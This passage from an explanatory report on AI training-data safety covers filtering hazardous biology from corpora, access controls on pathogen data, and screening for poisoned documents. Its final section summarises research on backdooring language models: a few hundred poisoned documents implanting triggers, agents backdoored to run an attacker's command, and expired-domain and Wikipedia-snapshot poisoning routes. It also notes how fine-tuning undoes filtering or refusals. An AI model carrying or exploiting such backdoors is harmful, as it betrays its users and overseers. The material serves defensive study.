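Lowering the threshold from high to medium removes about 60 harmless documents for each additional hazardous one, and lowering it from medium to low removes about 1,000. Most panels would probably stop lowering the threshold somewhere between those two ratios.

Most of the 5 million lost documents would be about biology and medicine. O'Brien and colleagues partly offset such losses in the final training mix by replacing removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the amount of science roughly constant and may help explain the good general scores.

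Adding a classifier as a second stage reduces false positives but also lets some hazardous documents through. If the blocklist finds 98% of hazardous documents and the classifier rejects 97% of those, the overall recall is 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95%. For a real corpus, a steward would have to estimate these rates from samples.

No one knows how many hazardous documents a filter can safely miss, either. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that larger models may need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each example. A filter that catches 95% of hazardous documents could therefore be adequate for one model but not for a larger successor.

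### Removing passages instead of pages

Deleting a whole document is wasteful when most of it is harmless. If a blogger quotes a virus protocol in a long post about the history of vaccines, a document-level filter can only remove the whole post or keep all of it, including the protocol.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens rather than whole documents. They tried two versions. In the first, the model still reads the unwanted tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. The second also replaces those tokens with a neutral placeholder, so the model never reads them.

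The models in one study were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They trained models with 521 million parameters, removing between 3% and 50% of tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering individual tokens consistently did less damage to biology than filtering whole documents.

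The advantage grew with scale. After document filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computation. After token replacement, the fraction was less than one seven-thousandth.

Models can learn from short passages in their training documents. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English documents, which learned some basic French because a few of those documents contained French phrases. A document filter strict enough to catch every such phrase would also remove a great deal of English.

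Labelling is difficult because almost nobody has a corpus in which experts have marked individual words. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features people can interpret, such as one for references to health. They labelled a sample of text with these features and trained a small classifier on it. The classifier disagreed with about 11% of the labels. Adding random errors to its labels made the filter much weaker. A lower threshold made up for poor labels, particularly in larger models, but somewhat reduced general performance.

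A developer normally wants a model to decline questions about a hazardous subject. After training to refuse medical questions, models with placeholders in their corpus refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary requests. This was unexpected, because a model would seem to need some knowledge of a subject to recognise questions about it. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

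A steward could distribute a corpus in which placeholders already replace the hazardous words. Leaving those words in the files and relying on the developer's training code to skip them would be harder to enforce.

### Keeping the knowledge behind a gate

Filtering keeps hazardous knowledge out of a model for all users, including a vaccine laboratory with a good reason to need it. Two newer methods let the model learn the hazardous material but control who can use that knowledge.

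*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from AE Studio with collaborators at Anthropic, describes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. The virology module, for example, learns from every virology paper in the training data, while the shared part of the network learns from such papers only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Much of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. The developer can then switch the module off for the public and leave it on for trusted users, or delete it before releasing the model's weights.

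The main experiment in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* used modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Switching the four modules on or off gives 16 combinations from one training run, whereas with filtering a developer would need to train a separate model for each combination. Switching a module off worked about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the removed knowledge was similarly hard to restore with a small amount of fine-tuning.

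GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. With only half of the training data labelled, a filter let all the unlabelled virology papers through. The filtered model predicted text in the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. Roland and colleagues think once a module specialises in virology, it also absorbs most of what the network learns from unlabelled virology papers. Coping with missing labels could be a large advantage for a steward with an imperfect classifier, since *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), an earlier study of removable knowledge, calls good labels at scale the critical challenge for data filtering.

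GRAM is still experimental. Anthropic has not used it in any production model and is unsure whether it ever will. The researchers measured how well models predict text, which may not reflect how much the models would help someone in a laboratory. They also don't know how well the separation persists after developers train a model to follow instructions.

Token Inoculation uses a secret marker to control access to hazardous knowledge. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) continued pretraining finished models on the WMDP papers, with the marker in front of each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tuned the models to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse when it is absent. The company that runs the model never supplies the marker, so ordinary users get refusals. Typing the marker into a question didn't bypass the refusals, and it made the main model refuse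 slightly more often.

Token Inoculation cut a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 79.2% to 17.9%, while the model kept 93% of its MMLU score. The WMDP result is below the 25% expected from guessing because the model refuses many questions outright. Plain refusal training cut WMDP accuracy to 1.9%, but the MMLU score fell from 79.7% to 47.9%. Token Inoculation still makes the model less useful to scientists. When asked for written answers instead of multiple-choice ones, the model refused 88% of the hazardous questions and 30% of the ordinary virology questions.

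The knowledge stays in the weights, so Token Inoculation protects only models that a company runs on its own servers. Lee and colleagues do not consider attackers who have the weights. A thief could fine-tune the stolen model to stop refusing, and releasing such a model openly would let anyone do the same.

Another approach uses the hazardous text to make a model worse at the subject. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternates normal training on a filtered corpus with steps that push the model away from the unwanted knowledge. To restore that knowledge in a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

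All three methods would change the steward's job because they require the developer to have the hazardous documents and their labels. The steward could not certify that the corpus is clean and would have to inspect the training code or the finished model instead.

### Whether hazardous knowledge comes apart from science

Most of these experiments assume that someone can remove dangerous knowledge and leave useful science behind. Researchers disagree about how far this is possible.

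O'Brien and colleagues are fairly optimistic about filtering hazardous technical text. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so a model not trained on those documents will lack the facts. They contrast this with toxic language, which a model can produce without specialised knowledge and which filtering has not reliably prevented. Their results and Anthropic's support this optimism, since both teams reduced hazardous knowledge with little or no measurable loss of other capabilities.

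Lee and colleagues argue that hazardous and harmless biology share vocabulary, concepts and causal explanations. They mapped how a model represents questions internally and found that a boundary drawn around 90% of the hazardous ones also enclosed 43% of the ordinary virology questions. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible for some subjects by any method, including theirs. Computer security is an obvious candidate, because repairing a flaw requires understanding how an attacker would exploit it.

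Casper and colleagues cite research in which models inferred knowledge from information scattered across their training data. Deleting a virus protocol achieves little if a model can piece it together from ordinary textbooks.

The evidence so far favours removing broad subjects. Casper and colleagues find that filtering whole fields of science or engineering gives durable protection, while filtering niche scientific topics does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Stewards therefore face a trade-off, because removing a narrow topic does the least damage to science but may not work, while removing a broad subject could make a model much less useful to biologists.

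The experiments also make separation look easier than it would be in practice. Medicine is a broad field with a fairly clear vocabulary, so it is easier to separate from biology than dangerous virology is from the rest of virology. WMDP tests factual knowledge, but a person trying to grow a virus also needs practical skill and help when something goes wrong.

A company that runs its own models could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users, as Rathi and Radford suggest. They found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could add the removed material back later without starting again. Splitting access this way doesn't work for an open-weight model, because the developer can't choose who uses it.

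### What developers say about their filters

Several leading developers report that they filter hazardous text, but almost none explain how. O'Brien and colleagues looked at public statements from companies including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic and found that none gave precise details of what they filtered, how they did it, how much they removed or how they judged the result.

OpenAI's gpt-oss is the best-known case because anyone can download it. In the model card, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI says it reused the pretraining filters from its earlier GPT-4o model to remove harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The quoted passage gives no threshold, recall or number of documents. Casper and colleagues report that a 2025 study found one implementation of filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. They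 think filtering's effectiveness may depend on implementation details, but they can't compare models precisely because developers often don't state in model cards how much data they filtered.

Newer disclosures are not necessarily better. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual and other unsuitable content, and sensitive personal data from Beam's pretraining corpus. It leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training. A reader who saw only the phrase "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" might well assume that the filtering covered virus protocols.

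Anthropic's study gives much more detail, including a threshold, F1 scores and a filter that failed, but it describes an experiment, not the filter used for any particular product. One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers told Fortune that big companies have the resources to filter their corpora: "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it."

### One filter for many developers

A steward could run one filter for many developers and publish the filter's error rates. This would make models easier to compare. It would also help small developers, including those who release open-weight models, because they can afford the computation but not the experts.

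A steward might help most by testing filters. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run and have to start again. A steward could find such problems beforehand by training small models on filtered and unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a $476,000 computing contract, which is a lot for a university group but little for several large companies sharing the cost. The steward could also publish its failures, so that developers wouldn't each have to discover that a particular classifier does well on synthetic documents but badly on real ones.

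Developers who share a filter also share its errors. The main corpus in *Deep Ignorance* was in English, and a steward that relied on a similar blocklist could catch a hazardous protocol in English but miss it in Turkish, for every developer it supplied. Separate filters would at least make different mistakes. An attacker would also have more reason to study a filter that many companies used.

A single threshold would suit some developers badly. A company that runs its own model and screens every conversation can tolerate more hazardous text in its corpus than one that releases the weights. The steward could score each document and let developers choose a threshold, with a stricter minimum for open-weight models. Even then, one organization would have great influence over what many models learn, and critics would reasonably worry about censorship.

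The steward would have to keep the scores from the public, just like its list of removed pages. The removed documents would also be good material for fine-tuning a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text their filter removed, even though it was only a fairly harmless stand-in. A steward with a better filter would hold a more dangerous collection. It could delete the text and keep only fingerprints, but then it could not recheck old decisions, retrain its classifier on past mistakes or supply developers who want to use a method like GRAM.

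## Restricting access to hazardous biological data

Filtering removes a document from one training corpus but leaves it on the web, where other developers can find it. Scientists who produce a dangerous dataset could keep it off the open web from the start and give access only to researchers with a good reason to use it.

Restricting access to hazardous biological data mainly concerns biological models, not chatbots. A biological model learns from sequences of DNA or protein much as a language model learns from words, and biologists use it to predict what a mutation will do or to design new proteins. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest version of one such model, Evo 2, learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Controls on this kind of data could cover the university laboratory's measurements of how mutations change the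 virus, but would not cover its virus protocol, which is a set of written instructions.

### What models lose without viral data

Some developers already choose to exclude viral data from training. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained on a dataset without most viral proteins. The developers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus tests as a result, and that Evo 2 did poorly on tests involving human viruses. The evidence from Evo 2 is weaker because nobody has trained an unfiltered version to compare it with.

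In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and academic collaborators published a more systematic comparison, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained versions of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some versions on a full public protein database and others on the database with progressively wider groups of proteins removed. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the entries. The widest removed all viral proteins and any close relatives in other organisms, about 4.8%.

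The researchers tested how well each model could fill in hidden parts of a protein sequence, predict how mutations affect a protein, and predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. On viral proteins, filtering made models of every size worse at filling in sequences, but it significantly worsened predictions about mutations only at the two largest sizes. On other proteins, filtering made almost no difference to either of these tests, and it slightly improved some models' predictions about folding.

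The effect grew with scale. The researchers scored the mutation test by how well a model's ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins by 0.196, but raised the score of a model trained without viral proteins by only 0.071. The filtered model therefore got

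0.071 ÷ 0.196 ≈ 36%

of the benefit of being larger. On non-viral proteins, both models gained about 0.23.

The averages hide large differences between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest filtered model's loss at filling in viral sequences. For some other families, filtering barely changed the predictions about mutations, so a regulator couldn't assume that withholding a family's sequences would make a model worse at predicting how those viruses behave. The researchers trained each model only once, and their tests measured prediction, not the ability to cause harm.

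The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had removed. Even the largest model matched its unfiltered counterpart after at most 20 hours on one high-end processor, which costs about $80 at $4 an hour. A model with 650 million parameters needed only about $15 of computing, so the cost rises with size but starts very low. They estimate that someone with suitable text could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for about $50.

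*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also found that fine-tuning can in some cases quickly restore knowledge excluded from pretraining.

### Public data and unreleased data

The $80 pays only for computing. An attacker would also need the removed proteins, but it is reasonable to assume they have them because the proteins came from a public database. If the data is public and the model is open-weight, filtering is only a minor obstacle to anyone with the technical skill to fine-tune a model. Putting the database behind a login now wouldn't help much, because people would keep the copies they have already downloaded.

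To get unreleased data, an attacker would have to steal it or repeat the experiments, which require money, equipment and expertise that fine-tuning does not. Keeping such data out of circulation would also help prevent misuse of already released models, because attackers would lack the data to fine-tune them. Bloomfield and colleagues propose restricting only newly created data, and argue that this could make it safer to release biological models openly.

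The easy recovery in the protein study therefore supports restricting access at the source for future data, but not for the viral sequences already in public databases. For those, a developer worried about misuse would probably have to restrict access to the model itself.

When the researchers in the protein study removed data from only some viral families, the medium-to-large models mostly got worse on those families and not on others. This result is more encouraging for data controls because it suggests that the models needed data from a family to become good at predicting its sequences. Controls on a few dangerous families might then work without making models much worse at studying the rest. Two of the study's authors also helped write the data-control proposal, so it would be useful for another group to repeat the work.

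But further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, restored part of the models' lost ability to predict the effects of viral mutations. The experiment also removed sequences, whereas the strictest proposed controls apply to measurements of what viruses do. Bloomfield and colleagues expect these measurements to matter most, because the behaviour of cells and whole organisms is too complex to predict easily from a genome. They acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach works widely, restricting the measurements would achieve less, and they say their framework would need revision.

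### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The higher the level, the more they expect the data to help a model acquire dangerous abilities, relative to the data's benefits. The table describes the levels in general terms.

| Level | What it covers | Who gets access | Main technical controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
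| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Anyone | None required |
| 1 | General data on the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users whose access the provider manages | Download logs, limits on volume, checks for unusual activity |
| 2 | Data on the behaviour of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with a verified identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks that help trace leaks |
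| 3 | Data on traits that make human viruses more dangerous | Users with approval for a particular use | A secure environment, decoy data, continuous monitoring |
| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than known natural viruses, from families that could cause human pandemics | Users who pass screening in advance | A secure environment with further identity checks and records of the data's history |

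The names resemble laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are separate, so an experiment in an ordinary laboratory could produce data at a high level. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) presented the framework to a wider audience in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in Science. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, in this version the government would also review outputs at the highest level and strictly control the resulting models.

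Level 1 looks like the weakest part of the scheme. It would apply to many ordinary virus genomes, and a new genome would usually add little to the huge number that anyone can already download. Researchers would face logs and download limits for a small gain in safety. The case for levels 3 and 4 is much stronger, because a single new dataset could contain measurements that exist nowhere else.

Several of the proposed controls also need more development. Hidden marks may not survive edits to the data. Software that looks for suspicious downloads needs a record of normal behaviour, which mostly doesn't exist yet. Recognising users by how they type would take months of observation for each person. Bloomfield and colleagues think that keeping data hidden throughout a research project, even from the people who run the computers, may be impossible. A provider could start with logs, identity checks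 and security keys, which are more familiar.

### Bringing the code to the data

Levels 3 and 4 depend on trusted research environments, which keep the data on a secure system. Researchers would normally download a dataset and analyse it on their own computers. Here, approved researchers send their code to the secure system, and only checked results leave.

OpenSAFELY, a system for studying health records in England, already works this way. Researchers write their code using dummy records, and the system runs it on the real ones. They never see an individual patient's record, and trained staff check the results for anything that could identify someone. The system also keeps a public log of every job, so outsiders can see how people use the data.

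Such environments usually follow the Five Safes, a set of rules covering people, projects, data, settings and outputs. For pathogen data, the operator would approve the virologist and the project, provide only the necessary data, and run the code on machines cut off from the internet. Staff would check the results for dangerous sequences or instructions as well as for private information. Like DATALOG, the Barcelona association that shares city data, the operator could end a researcher's access at any time.

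Training large AI models this way is much harder than analysing health records. Most health studies run on fairly ordinary servers, but a large training run needs a cluster of specialised processors inside the secure system. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest building dedicated clusters or working with large cloud companies. They note that existing environments have been proven at scale, but not for large AI training runs.

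The output is also harder to check than in health research, where the result is often a table that a person can read. Training produces a model with millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can read through those to see whether the model has memorised hazardous data. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore forbid researchers to take the parameters of models trained on highly hazardous material out of the environment. The environment would then need to keep running each model for as long as researchers wanted to use it.

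These difficulties may be manageable for specialised models. The largest model in the protein study has 3 billion parameters, which is small compared with commercial language models, and fine-tuning it took less than a day on one processor. A secure cluster of modest size could support many projects like that, but not the training of a leading language model, so developers would probably have to leave level 4 data out of general pretraining.

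To help pay for the clusters, Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply, with user fees covering some of the running costs. Pannu (2025), who co-wrote the framework, told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD* that an existing protected cloud system at the US Department of Energy could serve as a template.

### A board to assign the levels

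Someone has to decide which data belongs in each level. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. They base its design on four principles, each a response to problems with earlier American research rules.

Under current policy on risky research, scientists must judge whether they "reasonably anticipated" that an experiment would make a pathogen more infectious, and two careful scientists could disagree. The board would instead set clearer rules based on things that are easier to check, such as the viral family, the traits under study and the amount of data. The draft levels don't yet meet this standard because their definitions also rely on what is "reasonably anticipated". Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the board would have to make these definitions more objective.

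The US National Institutes of Health funds much of the research it oversees and delegates many decisions to committees at the researchers' own institutions. Bloomfield and colleagues worry that these bodies are too close to the work to judge its risks. Their plan still gives institutional or regional committees the first review, but the board they propose would write the rules and handle the more worrying experiments.

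**Deadlines and appeals.** NIH already restricts access to human genetic data through a database called dbGaP. Its committees can take months to consider a request, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Appeals are difficult or impossible. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues nonetheless recommend dbGaP as a model for biological data, because it matches the restrictions to the sensitivity of the data. A new system could use the same levels of access but decide requests faster.

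Many American biosafety rules apply only to institutions that take government money. A company that paid for its own experiments could ignore them, even if it produced the same data as a university. The board's rules would apply to both the company and the university.

A lead researcher would use a simple tool to classify the data before collecting any. A committee would then review the classification by a fixed deadline, and a researcher who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. Classifying data this early matters because one careless upload could make every later restriction pointless.

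The board would have to be a public agency to bind private laboratories. If it also kept fingerprints of the datasets it had restricted, a steward could search ordinary corpora for leaked copies, much as it would for known abuse images, without having to judge the biology.

National rules would not be enough in the long run, because a dataset published in one country is available everywhere. Bloomfield and colleagues say their framework needs every country with major biological laboratories to adopt similar rules. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) say in *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* that the US could make a useful start alone, since most data at the higher levels comes from there.

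### The risk of slowing an outbreak response

Data controls could do serious harm if they delayed research during an epidemic. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want policymakers to lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a "significant and ongoing" outbreak. This seems clearly right once everyone knows that an outbreak is significant, but much of the most valuable research happens before then.

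*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the framework to early 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using early data to choose vaccine candidates. The World Health Organization did not call the outbreak a pandemic until March. Some of those laboratory studies might have fallen under level 3 or 4, so an expert panel would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how far the virus would spread.

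The post supports the framework overall but argues that the exemption must work quickly, without waiting for a committee. A trigger set in advance, such as confirmed spread between people in more than one country, could lift the restrictions automatically. The board could then discuss whether to restore them for new data.

If an automatic trigger made the board lift the restrictions for a small outbreak that soon ended, the data would remain public permanently. A safer rule might release genomes and basic findings to everyone, while giving vaccine and diagnostic laboratories immediate access to the most sensitive measurements inside a secure environment. This would require approving many laboratories before an outbreak, including some in poorer countries, where an outbreak might well begin. Researchers without prior approval would still lose time.

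There is no good estimate of how often controls would prevent misuse or how much delay they would cause in an outbreak. The risk of delay seems to outweigh the benefit of controls for ordinary virus genomes, which are useful for tracking an outbreak and already widely available. For data on deliberately enhanced variants, the benefit probably outweighs the risk.

### What governments had adopted by late 2026

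No government or major research funder appears to have adopted the Biosecurity Data Levels or an equivalent set of rules. After a 2025 conference, more than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of controls on dangerous biological data, but not these particular levels. In August 2026, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues wrote that the US had no federal framework for judging whether biological training data could help someone cause harm. They recommended that NIH extend its graded access system to more kinds of data, and that Congress create a central office to set common standards.

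The closest American bill is the Web of Biological Data Act. Members of both parties introduced it on 11 June 2026, according to *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026) by NSCEB, a commission that advises Congress on biotechnology. The bill would create a single point of entry to high-quality biological data, especially data that the federal government manages or funds. The Energy Department would have a year to plan how to set it up at a national laboratory, according to NSCEB's fact sheet *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026).

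The bill's main purpose is to make data easier to use, so that American researchers can train better models and compete with China. In December 2025, Pannu urged Congress to pass the planned legislation and said it would include graded access controls to prevent misuse. In April 2026, EBRC (2026), a consortium of engineering biologists, also argued that a national system should open access broadly while protecting sensitive data. Without such protection, the system could make hazardous data easier to find. As of August, AIP's bill tracker, *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), listed no action beyond the bill's introduction.

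In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a binding rule restricting exports of certain advanced laboratory instruments that produce biological data, partly to limit other countries' ability to generate large datasets for AI. The rule does not stop an American laboratory from posting its own results online.

On 24 October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The lab's stated purpose is to use AI to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats, which is different from controlling access to data.

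Developers of biological models still decide for themselves which data to leave out. Pannu says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that some exclude viral data based on their "best guess" because they have no expert-backed guidance on which data is dangerous.

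## Screening for poisoned documents

Access controls depend on scientists being willing to keep dangerous data off the web, but a person who poisons a corpus wants the document to be public and to pass every filter between the web and the model. A university laboratory writes a virus protocol for other virologists, so a classifier can look for their vocabulary. A poisoner, however, writes the document to evade the classifier.

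Most research on poisoning concerns backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in its input, and then does what the attacker chose. Other poisoners just want models to repeat falsehoods. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group on data poisoning that gained 46,000 followers between January and August. It reports that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This shows that people are making organised attempts to mislead AI systems, but not that anyone has poisoned a pretraining corpus, because a search summary can pick up false claims from current web pages.

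### Pages that change after the check

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways a curator can check a page carefully and still pass on content that differs from what they checked.

One attack affects datasets that consist of links, such as LAION-5B. The curator looks at an image when compiling the list, but each developer downloads it later, perhaps years later. If the website's domain has expired by then, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, an earlier LAION dataset. Earlier experiments had found that poisoning this share of a dataset could be enough to affect an image model. The researchers bought some expired domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads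 of the affected datasets that an attacker could have poisoned.

The other attack depends on timing. Developers train on regularly published snapshots of Wikipedia. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes or hours, but if an article is copied before they do, the vandalism stays in that snapshot. Because the timing of the copying was predictable, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles, though they expected bans and limits on editing to reduce this in practice. They found no evidence that anyone had used expired domains to poison the two image datasets they checked.

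For datasets distributed as lists of image links, the researchers recommended that curators publish a cryptographic hash of each image, so that developers can discard any image that has changed. Six datasets adopted this: Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M, and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to the most popular download tool. But three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

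Hashes can be expensive in lost data. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who insisted on exact matches would have thrown away

1.8 million ÷ 2.9 million ≈ 62%

of the surviving images, presumably in most cases because a website had resized or recompressed them. Perceptual hashes tolerate such changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one. A steward could avoid the problem by keeping the original images and distributing those, if copyright law allowed it.

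For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators correct it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshot process.

Text corpora such as FineWeb are less exposed to changing links because they contain the text itself. However, a hash only proves that a document is the same one the curator collected, so it will still match if the page was already poisoned when Common Crawl copied it.

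### How few documents it takes

Researchers used to express the amount of data an attacker could poison as a percentage of the corpus, which made large models look fairly safe. For example, poisoning 0.1% of Olmo 3's main corpus would require about 5.9 billion tokens.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents more than on their percentage of the training data. The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus. At every model size, 250 were enough to implant a backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250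 documents contained 420,000 of about 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%.

The backdoor's only effect was to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model. In smaller experiments, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, the number of poisoned documents again mattered far more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor. The researchers did not test whether their backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a product.

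If the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same, a bigger corpus gives no protection. Nobody has tried such an attack on a corpus as large as Olmo 3's, but 420,000 poisoned tokens would be about one token in every 14 million in that corpus, and a person reading a random sample would almost certainly miss them. A bigger crawl also includes more pages where an attacker could plant text. Souly and colleagues therefore conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow.

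The figure of 250 does not apply to every kind of attack. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more harmful behaviour, in which an AI agent runs an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining corpus and then fine-tuned the models on clean data. Poisoning 0.1% of the corpus took about 500,000 documents, and the backdoor survived the fine-tuning. In the most successful version, their largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts.

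Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison with a trigger that worked less well. Cutting the number of poisoned documents from 500,000 to 2,500 lowered the success rate from 20% to 1.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but they suggest that complicated behaviours need much more poison than gibberish does. But 1.4% could be enough for an attacker if many people use the agent.

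Evidence conflicts on whether the number or the percentage of poisoned examples matters more in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered most there too. But *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack in which 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000, so the percentage seemed to matter. A steward should treat 250 poisoned documents as a warning of how few can be enough, not as a safe limit.

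### Why high recall may not be enough

A filter that removes 95% of hazardous biology text probably leaves a model knowing less biology, even if it misses some documents. With poison, the documents that get through may be all the attacker needs. If a backdoor takes 250 documents and a filter has recall *r*, the attacker has to get

250 ÷ (1 − *r*)

documents as far as the filter. That is 5,000 at 95% recall and 25,000 at 99%. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall.

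Even an imperfect filter makes poisoning harder, because most planted text never reaches a corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text planted in a web page's comments has a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. An attacker would therefore need to plant text on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into a corpus. A filter with 95% recall would raise that to 3.8 million pages, and someone would probably notice a campaign of that size.

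This calculation assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch each poisoned document. An attacker who finds a type of document that passes can write thousands more like it, and the filter could miss nearly all of them. A steward would therefore need to know the filter's recall on the type of poison it catches least often, as well as its average recall.

### Checking where a document came from

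A steward with the original crawl records could flag pages that changed suddenly after their domain got a new owner. Carlini and colleagues used a similar check in their search for real attacks. Most of the domains they flagged had innocent explanations, such as a registration that had briefly lapsed, so a steward would need to investigate before deleting a whole site.

Reputation is harder to judge. Carlini and colleagues point out that the web has no trusted reference copy and no moderator to spot malicious edits, so any list of trusted domains will be somewhat arbitrary. They suggest accepting a claim or an image only if it appears on many different sites. An attacker would then have to control more sites, but the rule would also exclude much of what makes the web useful, including local news and specialist research that appears in only one place.

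A reputable domain can also host poison in text its publisher didn't write, such as the comments below a sound newspaper article. A steward could separate comments from articles and apply a stricter rule to them. This would probably sacrifice little training data, since *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates that existing filters let through only 7.2% of ordinary comments. The filters let through planted comments at about the same rate, so a steward can't rely on them to single out the poison.

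Deduplication catches attackers who post the same text many times, but it works less well against reworded copies, which a language model can easily produce.

### Measured detection rates

Results of automatic screening vary widely with the material. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned images. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests anomaly detectors, which look for unusual examples, on mathematics exercises. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) runs ordinary curation filters on corrupted text that the Poison Fountain project supplies to AI crawlers.

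| Filter | Test material | Poison removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TraceGuard | 19 poisoned sets of captioned images | 98.4% on average |
| Three rival image filters | The same 19 sets | 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4% on average |
| Anomaly detectors | 100 poisoned exercises among 5,040 clean ones | 40% at best, and none in most cases |
| DCLM's quality classifier | Poison Fountain text | 57.4%, compared with 88.8% of ordinary English pages |

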